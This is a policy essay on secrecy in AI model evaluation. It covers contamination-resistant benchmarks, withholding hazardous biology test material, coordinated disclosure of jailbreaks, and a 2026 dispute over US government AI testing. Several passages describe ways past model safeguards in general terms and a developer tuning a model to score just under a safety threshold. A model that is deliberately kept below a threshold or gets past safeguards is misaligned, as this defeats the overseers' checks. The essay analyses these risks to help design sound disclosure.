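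NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it has set no dates for the programme's later phases. It also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. We can learn hardly anything from three image tests about a model's ability to write a contract or a computer program. For now, AITE is mainly useful as an example of how to run a private test, since its operator doesn't compete with the companies it tests and anyone can read the rules.

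### Files that models can read but not learn from

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) suggest avoiding secrecy altogether by publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. When a model reads a question, each of its layers computes and stores numbers for every token, which the model uses to write its answer. Ordinary training needs the words themselves, so an evaluator could publish only the stored numbers and let people load them directly into a model.

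For this to work, the question must be hard to recover, and the model must give about the same answer as it would to the original text. The numbers must also work in different models. Each model stores different numbers, so Al-Lawati and colleagues propose producing them with one widely used "anchor" model and translating them mathematically for the others.

This is an interesting idea, but it is far from a usable test. The translation would be approximate, so a low score might reflect a bad translation rather than a weak model. With a closed model, only the developer could load the numbers. A more basic problem is that the numbers could reveal the question. In a standard design, some of the numbers that the first layer stores for a token depend only on that token, so anyone with a copy of the anchor model could compute them for every token in its vocabulary, look for matches, and read the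 question. The publisher would have to find a way to disguise or withhold that layer's numbers and still leave the model able to answer.

### Temporary secrets

The other alternatives keep questions secret for a limited time. In the sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose, even the types of task are secret until developers have committed to a final version of their model, so nobody can prepare for, say, summarising legal documents. People who write tasks can't enter models. The rules are public in advance, including the time limits and how the organisers will handle errors. The organisers also publish a hash of the encrypted questions, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file, so people can later check that the questions haven't changed.

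Once the organisers of an annual exam have released the tasks, anyone can check the answer key for errors. It also doesn't matter if a developer logs the questions, since nobody will use them again. But a model released a month later would have no score until the next exam, and developers release models so often that the results would be out of date for most of the year. An annual exam would be good for settling a disputed claim about a few leading models, but it wouldn't be much use to buyers choosing a model.

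Expiring questions are used for one round of testing and then replaced. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, which produces a new test every six months from recent scientific papers. A program writes the questions from passages in these papers, so each new round takes little work. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones, or choose the sentence that comes next. After the test, the researchers publish the questions and mark them as expired.

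They also compare each model's results on old public tests with its results on the new private ones. For a pair of tests in the same subject, with public accuracy *P* and private accuracy *Q*, the comparison is

$$2 \times \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

A model with 80% on the public test and 60% on the private one gets about 0.29. The full measure averages this over all the pairs and adds a similar term for tests that have no partner. Putting sentences in order may be harder than answering the public questions, so a high number doesn't prove cheating. The measure is more useful for comparing models, since all of them face the same difference in difficulty.

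Automatically generated questions have limits. Model rankings from ArxivRoll's three types of question correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those from Chatbot Arena, so the questions measure something related to what people like, but people rarely need a model to put shuffled paragraphs back in order. The papers are also public before the test begins, so a model with web access could look up the passage. Human authors can write questions about more useful tasks, but someone has to pay them every six months.

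Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that when a test changes, it is hard to tell whether models have improved or the questions have become easier. An evaluator can partly solve this by holding back some questions from each round and reusing them in the next. If last year's model gets 70% on this year's new questions and 75% on the repeated ones, the new questions are probably a little harder. The repeated questions must stay secret longer than the rest, and the evaluator should replace them before too many developers have seen them.

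## Which tests are too dangerous to publish?

If an ordinary private question leaks, the evaluator has to replace it, but nobody gets hurt. Other test material could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, or show a rival government what an intelligence agency can do. Evaluators have good reasons to hide such material, but it is usually only part of a test, and they can normally still publish what they tested, how they tested it and roughly how the model scored.

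"National security" covers four separate arguments for secrecy, which justify hiding different things for different lengths of time:

| What could do harm | What to hide | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons or attack knowledge | The answer key, the most specific questions, the model's good answers | Indefinitely, with regular reviews |
| Ways past a model's safeguards, and unfixed software flaws | Working prompts, transcripts, technical details | Until the repair, or a deadline |
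| Results and thresholds | Occasionally a model's name or a detailed result; rarely the threshold | Until the repair, or until a new test replaces the old one |
| A state's own secrets | Anything that reveals what the government knows, fears or can do | Until a review finds that it no longer matters |

### What the government institutes recommend

ISED, Canada's industry department, wrote a guide to disclosure as part of a 2026 series by members of the international network of government AI institutes. ISED starts from the position that evaluators should be as open as they can. Even in a dangerous field, it asks them to publish the test's purpose and method, and the model's version and settings.

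ISED then names three kinds of material to withhold, and suggests what to do instead of publishing it:

- Datasets with dangerous contents. The evaluator can explain how experts wrote and checked the questions, describe them in general terms and perhaps add invented examples. Vetted people who need the real questions can still get them.
- Lessons from attacking a model's safeguards. The evaluator can send these securely to the developer or to a government institute, and give everyone else a high-level description.
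- Questions at risk of contamination. The evaluator can keep some back and compare the model's scores on the public and private parts.

ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. How much to withhold depends on which of them will read the material. ISED also asks evaluators to consider what readers could infer. For example, reporting that a model "refused in every language except Welsh" would nearly reveal the attack.

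This advice is sensible but incomplete. ISED's list omits scores, pass thresholds and a government's own secrets, so evaluators have to work out for themselves how to handle those.

### When the answer key is a manual

A full answer key to a test of weapons knowledge is close to a manual. *Hashmarks* (2023) gives the example of a hypothetical bioterrorism benchmark, whose published answer key would work as an FAQ on the subject. The questions alone give away less, but a good set can still show an attacker which problems specialists think are important.

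An answer key written by experts tells a beginner which answers are correct. Much of the same knowledge is already in journals and textbooks, and an attacker could put the questions to a downloaded open-weight model, but a beginner would still have to check those answers. The key is most dangerous for the questions that models get wrong, because no model will supply the correct answers. There is good reason not to hide facts that any biology student knows, since they are easy to find elsewhere.

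This kind of secrecy has no obvious end date, but knowledge sometimes becomes widely known, so someone should review the hidden questions every few years and release those that no longer need to be secret.

Evaluators can also sort their questions by risk. *BioTIER* (2026) has 542 handwritten biology prompts for testing whether models refuse the right requests. It recommends that models refuse the most dangerous tier no matter who asks, answer the middle tier for verified researchers and answer the harmless tier for everyone. Biosecurity researchers would need extra vetting to get the most dangerous prompts. Publishing the whole set would expose those prompts, while withholding it would also keep hundreds of fairly harmless ones secret.

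### WMDP: a public stand-in for dangerous questions

In 2024, many tests of dangerous knowledge were private, and outside researchers had no common way to measure whether a safeguard worked. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by releasing 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, were close to the dangerous knowledge but safe enough to publish.

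The questions cover precursor knowledge that a person would have to learn first, less sensitive neighbouring topics, and single components of something that is dangerous only as a whole. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it at once. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against American export controls. The released set is now smaller, at 3,668 questions according to *ICCU* (2026).

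The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, so Li and colleagues concluded that the public set was a reasonable proxy. This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin, because with 122 questions a score of 65% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and neither model was at the frontier even at the time.

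Publication did let researchers work on safeguards in the open. Li and colleagues used the WMDP benchmark to test "unlearning", extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. One model's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. Its score on ordinary virology questions also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%. In a related model, further training restored the computer security knowledge that unlearning had removed. Outsiders could repeat these experiments and try to improve on the results, and researchers still use WMDP to test new methods.

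A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. It may also have memorised the answers, since many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions in 2024, which leaves little room to compare today's best models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that even a reduced score does not prove the dangerous capability has gone.

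Another option is to publish a test with the dangerous details blanked out. *BioDisclose* (2026) measures how much sensitive information a model reveals when people try to persuade it to answer. Its release policy covers descriptions of all 24 scenarios, the marking scheme, the analysis code and the overall results. Placeholders replace the sensitive names, quantities and procedures in the prompts and answers. Readers can judge the method, but they must apply for the restricted material to rerun the exact test.

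### Secrets that end with a repair

ISED compares a published record of successful jailbreaks to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". A hacking test built on real software raises the same problem if the software has unpatched flaws. In both cases, the evaluator has to hide the working prompts, the transcripts and any technical detail that would let a reader repeat the attack.

Software security has a good method for this, usually called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a fix and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can learn from them. Many researchers also set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the fix is out. Without a deadline, the maker could ignore the report and rely on the researcher's silence.

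AI evaluators could copy most of this. If the developer hosts the model, they might publish sooner after a fix, because the developer can update the model for everybody at once. With ordinary software, users often install fixes late, and attackers can study a fix to learn how to attack those who haven't installed it.

AI models also pose some difficulties that ordinary software mostly doesn't. A slightly different wording may still work after one jailbreak prompt is blocked, so the evaluator should test some variations before publishing. The same trick may work on other companies' models, so those companies need a warning too. Downloaded copies of open-weight models never get the fix, so the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month limit is a useful default only for hosted models. For open-weight models, an evaluator has to decide case by case.

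Sometimes publication adds almost nothing to the danger. Li and colleagues published two strings of near-gibberish that made an open-weight model answer questions it had refused, along with the vague first sentence of each answer. Hiding the strings would have achieved very little, because the method for finding them was already public and took fewer than 50 steps of automated search.

The main drawback of secrecy is that defenders can't act on a flaw they don't know about. A hospital might run vulnerable software for three months while the maker works on a fix. Evaluators can reduce this harm by telling the defenders who can act on the flaw, on condition that they keep it confidential. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, as Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. If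 attackers are already using a flaw, there is little reason to wait, and the evaluator should at least publish a warning and a way to reduce the risk.

### Can a score help an attacker?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists a test's results as potentially hazardous information. An attacker could use a table of scores to choose the most helpful model. A developer that learned it was behind its rivals might also neglect safety to catch up.

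Publishing a score could help attackers choose a model, but this risk is usually small. A score of 65% contains no instructions, so it is much less dangerous than the questions and answers that produced it. Attackers can already guess which models are most capable from any general leaderboard, because dangerous abilities tend to rise with overall ability. If the model is open-weight, a competent group can download it and run its own test. A less competent group might not manage this, so delaying the result could help a little if defenders use the time to prepare.

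A detailed result can be more dangerous. If it shows that one model has much weaker safeguards than its rivals, or fails on a particular topic, attackers know what to target. In that case, the Frontier Model Forum would withhold the model's name, and the evaluator can also withhold the topic until the developer has fixed the problem. One such result doesn't justify hiding the scores of every model in the test.

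Competitors will rarely learn much from one more score, because developers already publish their best results on launch day. An evaluator who is still worried could publish whether the model passed a safety threshold instead of its exact score.

Publishing a threshold could also help developers evade it. Suppose a government demands extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a biology test. A developer could train its model to score 59% and remain just as dangerous. To do that reliably, it would need the questions, a very similar test of its own, or many attempts at the official one. If the questions are private and the number of attempts is limited, knowing the threshold doesn't help much.

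The evaluator can also make the trick less attractive by accounting for uncertainty in the score. On a 100-question test, a score of 59% has a 95% interval of about 49% to 68%, so the model may well be above the 60% line. A sensible rule would require more testing for any model whose interval includes 60%. Using several different tests would also help, since the developer would have to get the model to score just below the line on all of them.

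A secret threshold may also be known to the companies most able to exploit it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large developers have read the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing models, while open-source developers were mostly left out. The large developers can therefore plan around rules that smaller companies and outside critics have to guess.

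Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should hide details that would help an attacker, but says there is no reason to hide definitions or general criteria. This is usually the better policy. If an exact number would help developers cheat, the government can keep that number secret until it replaces the test, and still publish what the test is meant to detect.

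### What a secret test reveals about a government

A government's test questions reflect what its experts know. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that hacking tests need agencies that understand offensive operations, and biological risk tests need agencies with expertise in dangerous pathogens. Scale sells evaluation services to governments, so it benefits from such arrangements, but the point is reasonable. If those experts write a question about an unusual way into a computer system, a foreign reader may conclude that their agency knows the method and perhaps uses it.

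Hickok gives a version of the argument based on defense. Adversaries who could study the American test might work out which attacks the government can detect, and choose others. Gaps in the test would also suggest what the government has overlooked or doesn't fear. Even a pass threshold can show how much help officials think an attacker would need.

Critics often compare AI tests with drug trials and car crash tests, which are not secret. Semafor concedes that a fully secret process does not inspire confidence, but argues that governments would want to keep knowledge of offensive hacking private anyway. The comparison with cars fails here, because a manufacturer can use knowledge of the crash test to build a safer car, while an attacker can use knowledge of how a government detects attacks to avoid detection. But many AI tests have nothing to do with a government's methods. A test of whether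 a model refuses to help with a well-known type of fraud is much more like a crash test, and nobody should classify it just because an intelligence agency ran it.

Secrecy also keeps results from people who need them. Hickok warns that many security professionals at companies running power grids and other critical services won't see the results of the classified American test. Some of the people who built a model might not see them either if they lack clearance, and they can't fix weaknesses they don't know about.

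Agencies can partly solve this by writing an unclassified version that leaves out how they discovered the weakness. A power company needs to know that a new model can find flaws in a certain kind of control system, and what to do about it, but not which secret method the agency tested.

A government could also run a public stand-in alongside its classified test, as Li and colleagues did with their 122 private questions, and announce whether models rank in about the same order on both. Outsiders could then rely on the public test for most purposes if the rankings match, and would at least know it is a poor guide if they don't.

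Testing foreign models needs particular care. Scale points out that Chinese developers won't volunteer their models for American tests. An agency that tried its secret questions on a Chinese company's website would reveal them to that company. If the model's weights are available, the agency can avoid this by running the model on its own computers. For closed foreign models, it should probably use only questions whose exposure would do little harm.

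A government should also decide in advance when to reconsider keeping a test secret. It could review each test after a few years, or sooner if the methods behind it become public or stop working.

### A dangerous subject with a public result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much evaluators can publish in a dangerous field. The trial tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Models had done very well on written tests of this knowledge. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). But a model that answers an expert's questions well may not be much help to a beginner doing the laboratory work.

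The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and divided them at random into two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the programs that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

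The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with any effect from a large reduction in the completion rate to a large increase.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

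The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models it tested are also well over a year old. The result is evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It doesn't show what current models can do, or how much they would help someone with training.

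The researchers could publish so much because they had designed the tasks to be safe from the start. They used harmless materials, including a virus that doesn't cause disease, and chose tasks that did not add up to a procedure for making anything dangerous. Participants received only general goals, so there were no secret instructions to leak. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it. Hong and colleagues disclose that two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum (the developers' association), each had a representative on that board.

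They published the design, the exact standard for success in each task, the results, the analysis plan and the code, but the downloadable material does not include participants' conversations with the models. Leaving these out is sensible, because they record dozens of people spending weeks asking unrestricted models for help with laboratory work. But without them, outsiders can't check how well the participants used the models, which might explain part of the result.

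People can still learn a lot from overall results alone. In another study, Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it, but they did the tasks at a computer. Readers of both studies learn that success at a computer may not carry over to a laboratory. Scale Labs also reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Developers and governments can act on that number, and it gives attackers no new technique.

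There is some evidence that published results change how people judge the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that surveyed forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw one another's predictions. It is unclear how much of this change came from the results and how much from seeing other people's predictions, and people can agree on a wrong answer. But a debate about biological risk is likely to go better if everyone has the same data.

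### A worked disclosure for a biology test

Suppose a government institute tests a new model, Model X, before its release. The test has 240 stand-in questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory and 60 sensitive questions written by experts with security clearance. With the safeguards off, the model answers 173 of the stand-in questions correctly (72%) and 39 of the sensitive ones (65%). With the safeguards on, testers find a way of phrasing requests that gets dangerous answers in 9 of 20 attempts.

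The developer has lent the institute a copy of the model, so the sensitive questions never pass through the developer's servers. The institute could then divide the material like this:

| | Public | Developer | Cleared officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-in questions | A few examples | A larger sample | All |
| Sensitive questions and answers | Number and general subject only | General subject and type of weakness | All |
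| Scores | Overall, with intervals | By topic | By topic, with transcripts |
| Rule for extra safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the threat assessment behind it |
| Way past the safeguards | That it existed and when the developer fixed it | Full prompts and transcripts | Full prompts and transcripts |
| Decision about release | Yes, with a short reason | Yes, with full reasons | Yes, with full reasons |

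The public notice could be quite short:

> The institute tested Model X, version 2.1, before its release. With its safeguards off, the model answered 173 of 240 questions about laboratory problems correctly (72%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 77%). Human specialists averaged 60%. Under the institute's published rule, a model needs extra safeguards if its whole interval is above the specialists' average, so Model X needs them. The model scored similarly on 60 more questions, which the institute will not publish. Testers also found one way past the model's safeguards. The developer has fixed this, and the institute has retested it. The test does not show how much the model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. The developer provided access to the model but did not pay for the test.

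The institute could use the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, which has 28 criteria in six categories, to decide what to put in a longer report. Some developers already give government institutes much more detail than they give the public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements, which a private briefing can't do.

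The developer can strengthen the safeguards without the 60 sensitive answers if it knows the general subject and has the full record of the successful attack. If its engineers need more, someone with clearance could inspect the material at the institute without taking a copy.

Only the officials who need access see everything, and only for as long as they need it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends similar limits for outside evaluators who work with developers' models. The risks it lists, which can also arise in a government office, include accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended.

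On the day it confirmed the attack, the institute would tell the developer and the officials. It would publish the notice after the developer repaired the weakness, or within 90 days even if the developer had not. In that case, the institute would disclose in the notice that a weakness remained, without describing it. A year later, it could publish a general account of the attack if variations of it no longer worked. Every two years, a panel that had not written the sensitive questions would review them, and the institute would announce how many were still secret.

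If Model X were an open-weight model, its developer could not repair the copies people had already downloaded. In that case, the institute should publish the scores and the warning promptly rather than wait for a fix. It should keep the attack private and brief those who can make misuse harder in other ways, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA and can screen their orders.

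## What happened when the United States stopped publishing its tests of AI models?

Until June 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, published test results for some AI models. The White House then told it to stop. The administration also set up a classified test of hacking ability and wrote rules for reviewing new models, but it has shown the rules only to selected companies. A nonprofit sued to see them, and in October the government refused to release any part of them.

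The government has a good case for hiding its test questions and a fair case for hiding its exact threshold. Its case for hiding the rules is weak, and it has hardly tried to explain why the public should no longer see reports like CAISI's.

### What CAISI used to publish

On May 1, 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. DeepSeek had reported scores roughly level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

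CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which it described as held out, meaning that developers should not have seen the questions. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test how well a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was a "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside organisations may have seen. CAISI ran the model itself on cloud computers, so it didn't have to send these questions to DeepSeek.

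| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | No | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

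DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks but was ahead or within five points on the others. Contamination could explain part of this pattern, but probably not all of it, because CAISI built the hacking test from challenges on a university's training platform. GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics contests are also so easy for current models that their scores can't differ much.

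To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub>, each task *j* gets a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 75% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

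The result depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model did worst, out of nine, carry half the total weight, so someone who needs a model for mathematics can reasonably ignore the eight-month figure. CAISI also disclosed that it estimated the model's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

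Details like these are especially useful because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, and readers might suspect it of choosing tests that make a Chinese model look bad. CAISI addressed this concern by committing to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. And it reported a result that favoured DeepSeek, whose model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

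The government had not always published its results, though. In October 2024, researchers attacked several AI systems to find their weaknesses, in a red-teaming exercise that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, helped to organise. *Wired* reported in 2025 that NIST had written up the results but never published them, apparently because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

CAISI was still the natural body to run public tests. When the Commerce Department gave it that name in June 2025, the center's tasks included leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

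### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build two things.

The first was "a classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The White House text provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't mention sharing them with the public. Officials decide what is appropriate.

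The second was a voluntary framework, which the order does not describe as classified. Developers can ask the government whether a new model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

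An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days instead of 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft over fears for innovation. The paper also points out that the final order leaves several questions open, including what happens if the 30 days run out before the testing is finished, or if the government and the developer disagree about the danger.

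CAISI doesn't appear in the order. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

### CAISI goes quiet

About a week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. The story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on people familiar with the matter and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials responsible.

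CAISI kept testing models for the government, but the White House had already made it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some officials saw the halt in publication as a struggle over who would control testing, and complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. When asked, a White House spokeswoman said many agencies were working closely together, but her answer didn't explain why the reports had to stop.

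The reports did not resume after the August 1 deadline for the new process. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the unit was still not publishing its research. A two-month pause until the new process was ready would have been easy to defend, because officials might have needed time to decide which results were safe to release.

### Anthropic's models disappear for 19 days

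The government made its first big decision of the summer before the classified test could have been ready. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide.

The government was apparently reacting to a tip from another company about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the tip apparently came from Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its work had little influence on the outcome.

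The department relied on export-control powers that no administration had used before to control access to an AI model, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether they suit that use. Before lifting the controls on June 30, the department let a few trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them.

The government may have been right about the danger. If the tip described a working attack on the safeguards, officials had good reason to keep the details secret until Anthropic fixed the problem. They could still have told customers what kind of danger they had found and what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Hospitals and banks that relied on these models had no way to plan for the next such order.

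### A framework for invited companies

On August 3, an unnamed official said that the voluntary framework was complete and that the White House would not publish it. The official admitted that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios's reporting, adds that the government would share its criteria and testing method only with the developers and researchers who needed them.

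Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia came to the White House for a briefing the next day. Companies without an invitation could either join a voluntary programme without reading its rules or stay out without knowing what the consequences might be. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had raised this problem before the meeting.

It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The order creates no licence, but a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two models in 90 minutes would hesitate to refuse. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners.

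### Thirty records, none released

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework, the names of those taking part and the legal basis for the programme. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, with exceptions such as state secrets and confidential business information. The offices produced no records, and Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

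Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", including the terms companies agree to and the criteria for giving or refusing access to a model. It does not seek the classified benchmarks or the threshold. In a separate motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the release by September 30 of everything that wasn't exempt, with a list justifying anything withheld.

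The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30, the government sent the list but none of the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records, 60 pages in all:

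- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the only record the government offered on the programme's legal basis. It claimed the protection for internal deliberations here too.
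- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that they contain confidential business information, because the names come from customer lists that companies had submitted, and it again cited national security and the 2015 law.

The government warned in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also claimed that it could not safely release any part of any document.

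That is hard to believe of the framework. The order had already made public the 30 days, the trusted partners and the NSA director's role, and a document that carries out the order must repeat some of this. The national security exemption also applies only to properly classified information, and an official had called the framework unclassified in August. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the framework may contain a few classified details, but the government hasn't publicly explained which. The claim about internal deliberations is also weak, because the framework is a finished set of rules and the White House briefed outside companies on it.

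The government has a stronger case for withholding the 28 messages. A list of companies that hold an unreleased hacking tool would help anyone who wanted to steal the tool. But officials could black out the names and release the criteria for choosing the companies, if the messages contain any.

No news outlet had reported a court ruling on these claims by early December.

### Where things stood in early December

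CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that he ordered agencies in September to use it. The name does not describe how capable the tested models are.

The unit also had no permanent director. The White House had removed one in April within days of his appointment, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften the unit's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more of the money and attention it needs.

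On December 3, the administration met six companies that had signed its voluntary safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed to do. By the end of the year, each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, 2027. These steps could improve testing, but the announced list doesn't commit the companies to publishing any results.

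Congress may force the release of more information. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committees can demand documents that the public can't get, though it is too early to know whether they will investigate this framework.

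### Three secrets in one dispute

People on both sides often talk about "the secret tests", but the government is keeping at least three different things secret:

| Secret | Who is meant to see it | Is Protect Democracy asking for it? | Do the security arguments cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classified test questions | Government testers | No | Yes |
| The threshold for a covered model | Developers and researchers who need it | No | The exact figure, perhaps |
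| The rules, and the reasons for each decision | Companies in the programme | Yes, for the rules | Only certain details |

The questions are the easiest to defend, since they could reveal an agency's own hacking methods.

The threshold is a harder case. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), published two days after the White House announcement, cites a useful precedent. For decades, the US government published export limits for encryption and computer hardware, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the limit and know whether it needed permission to export.

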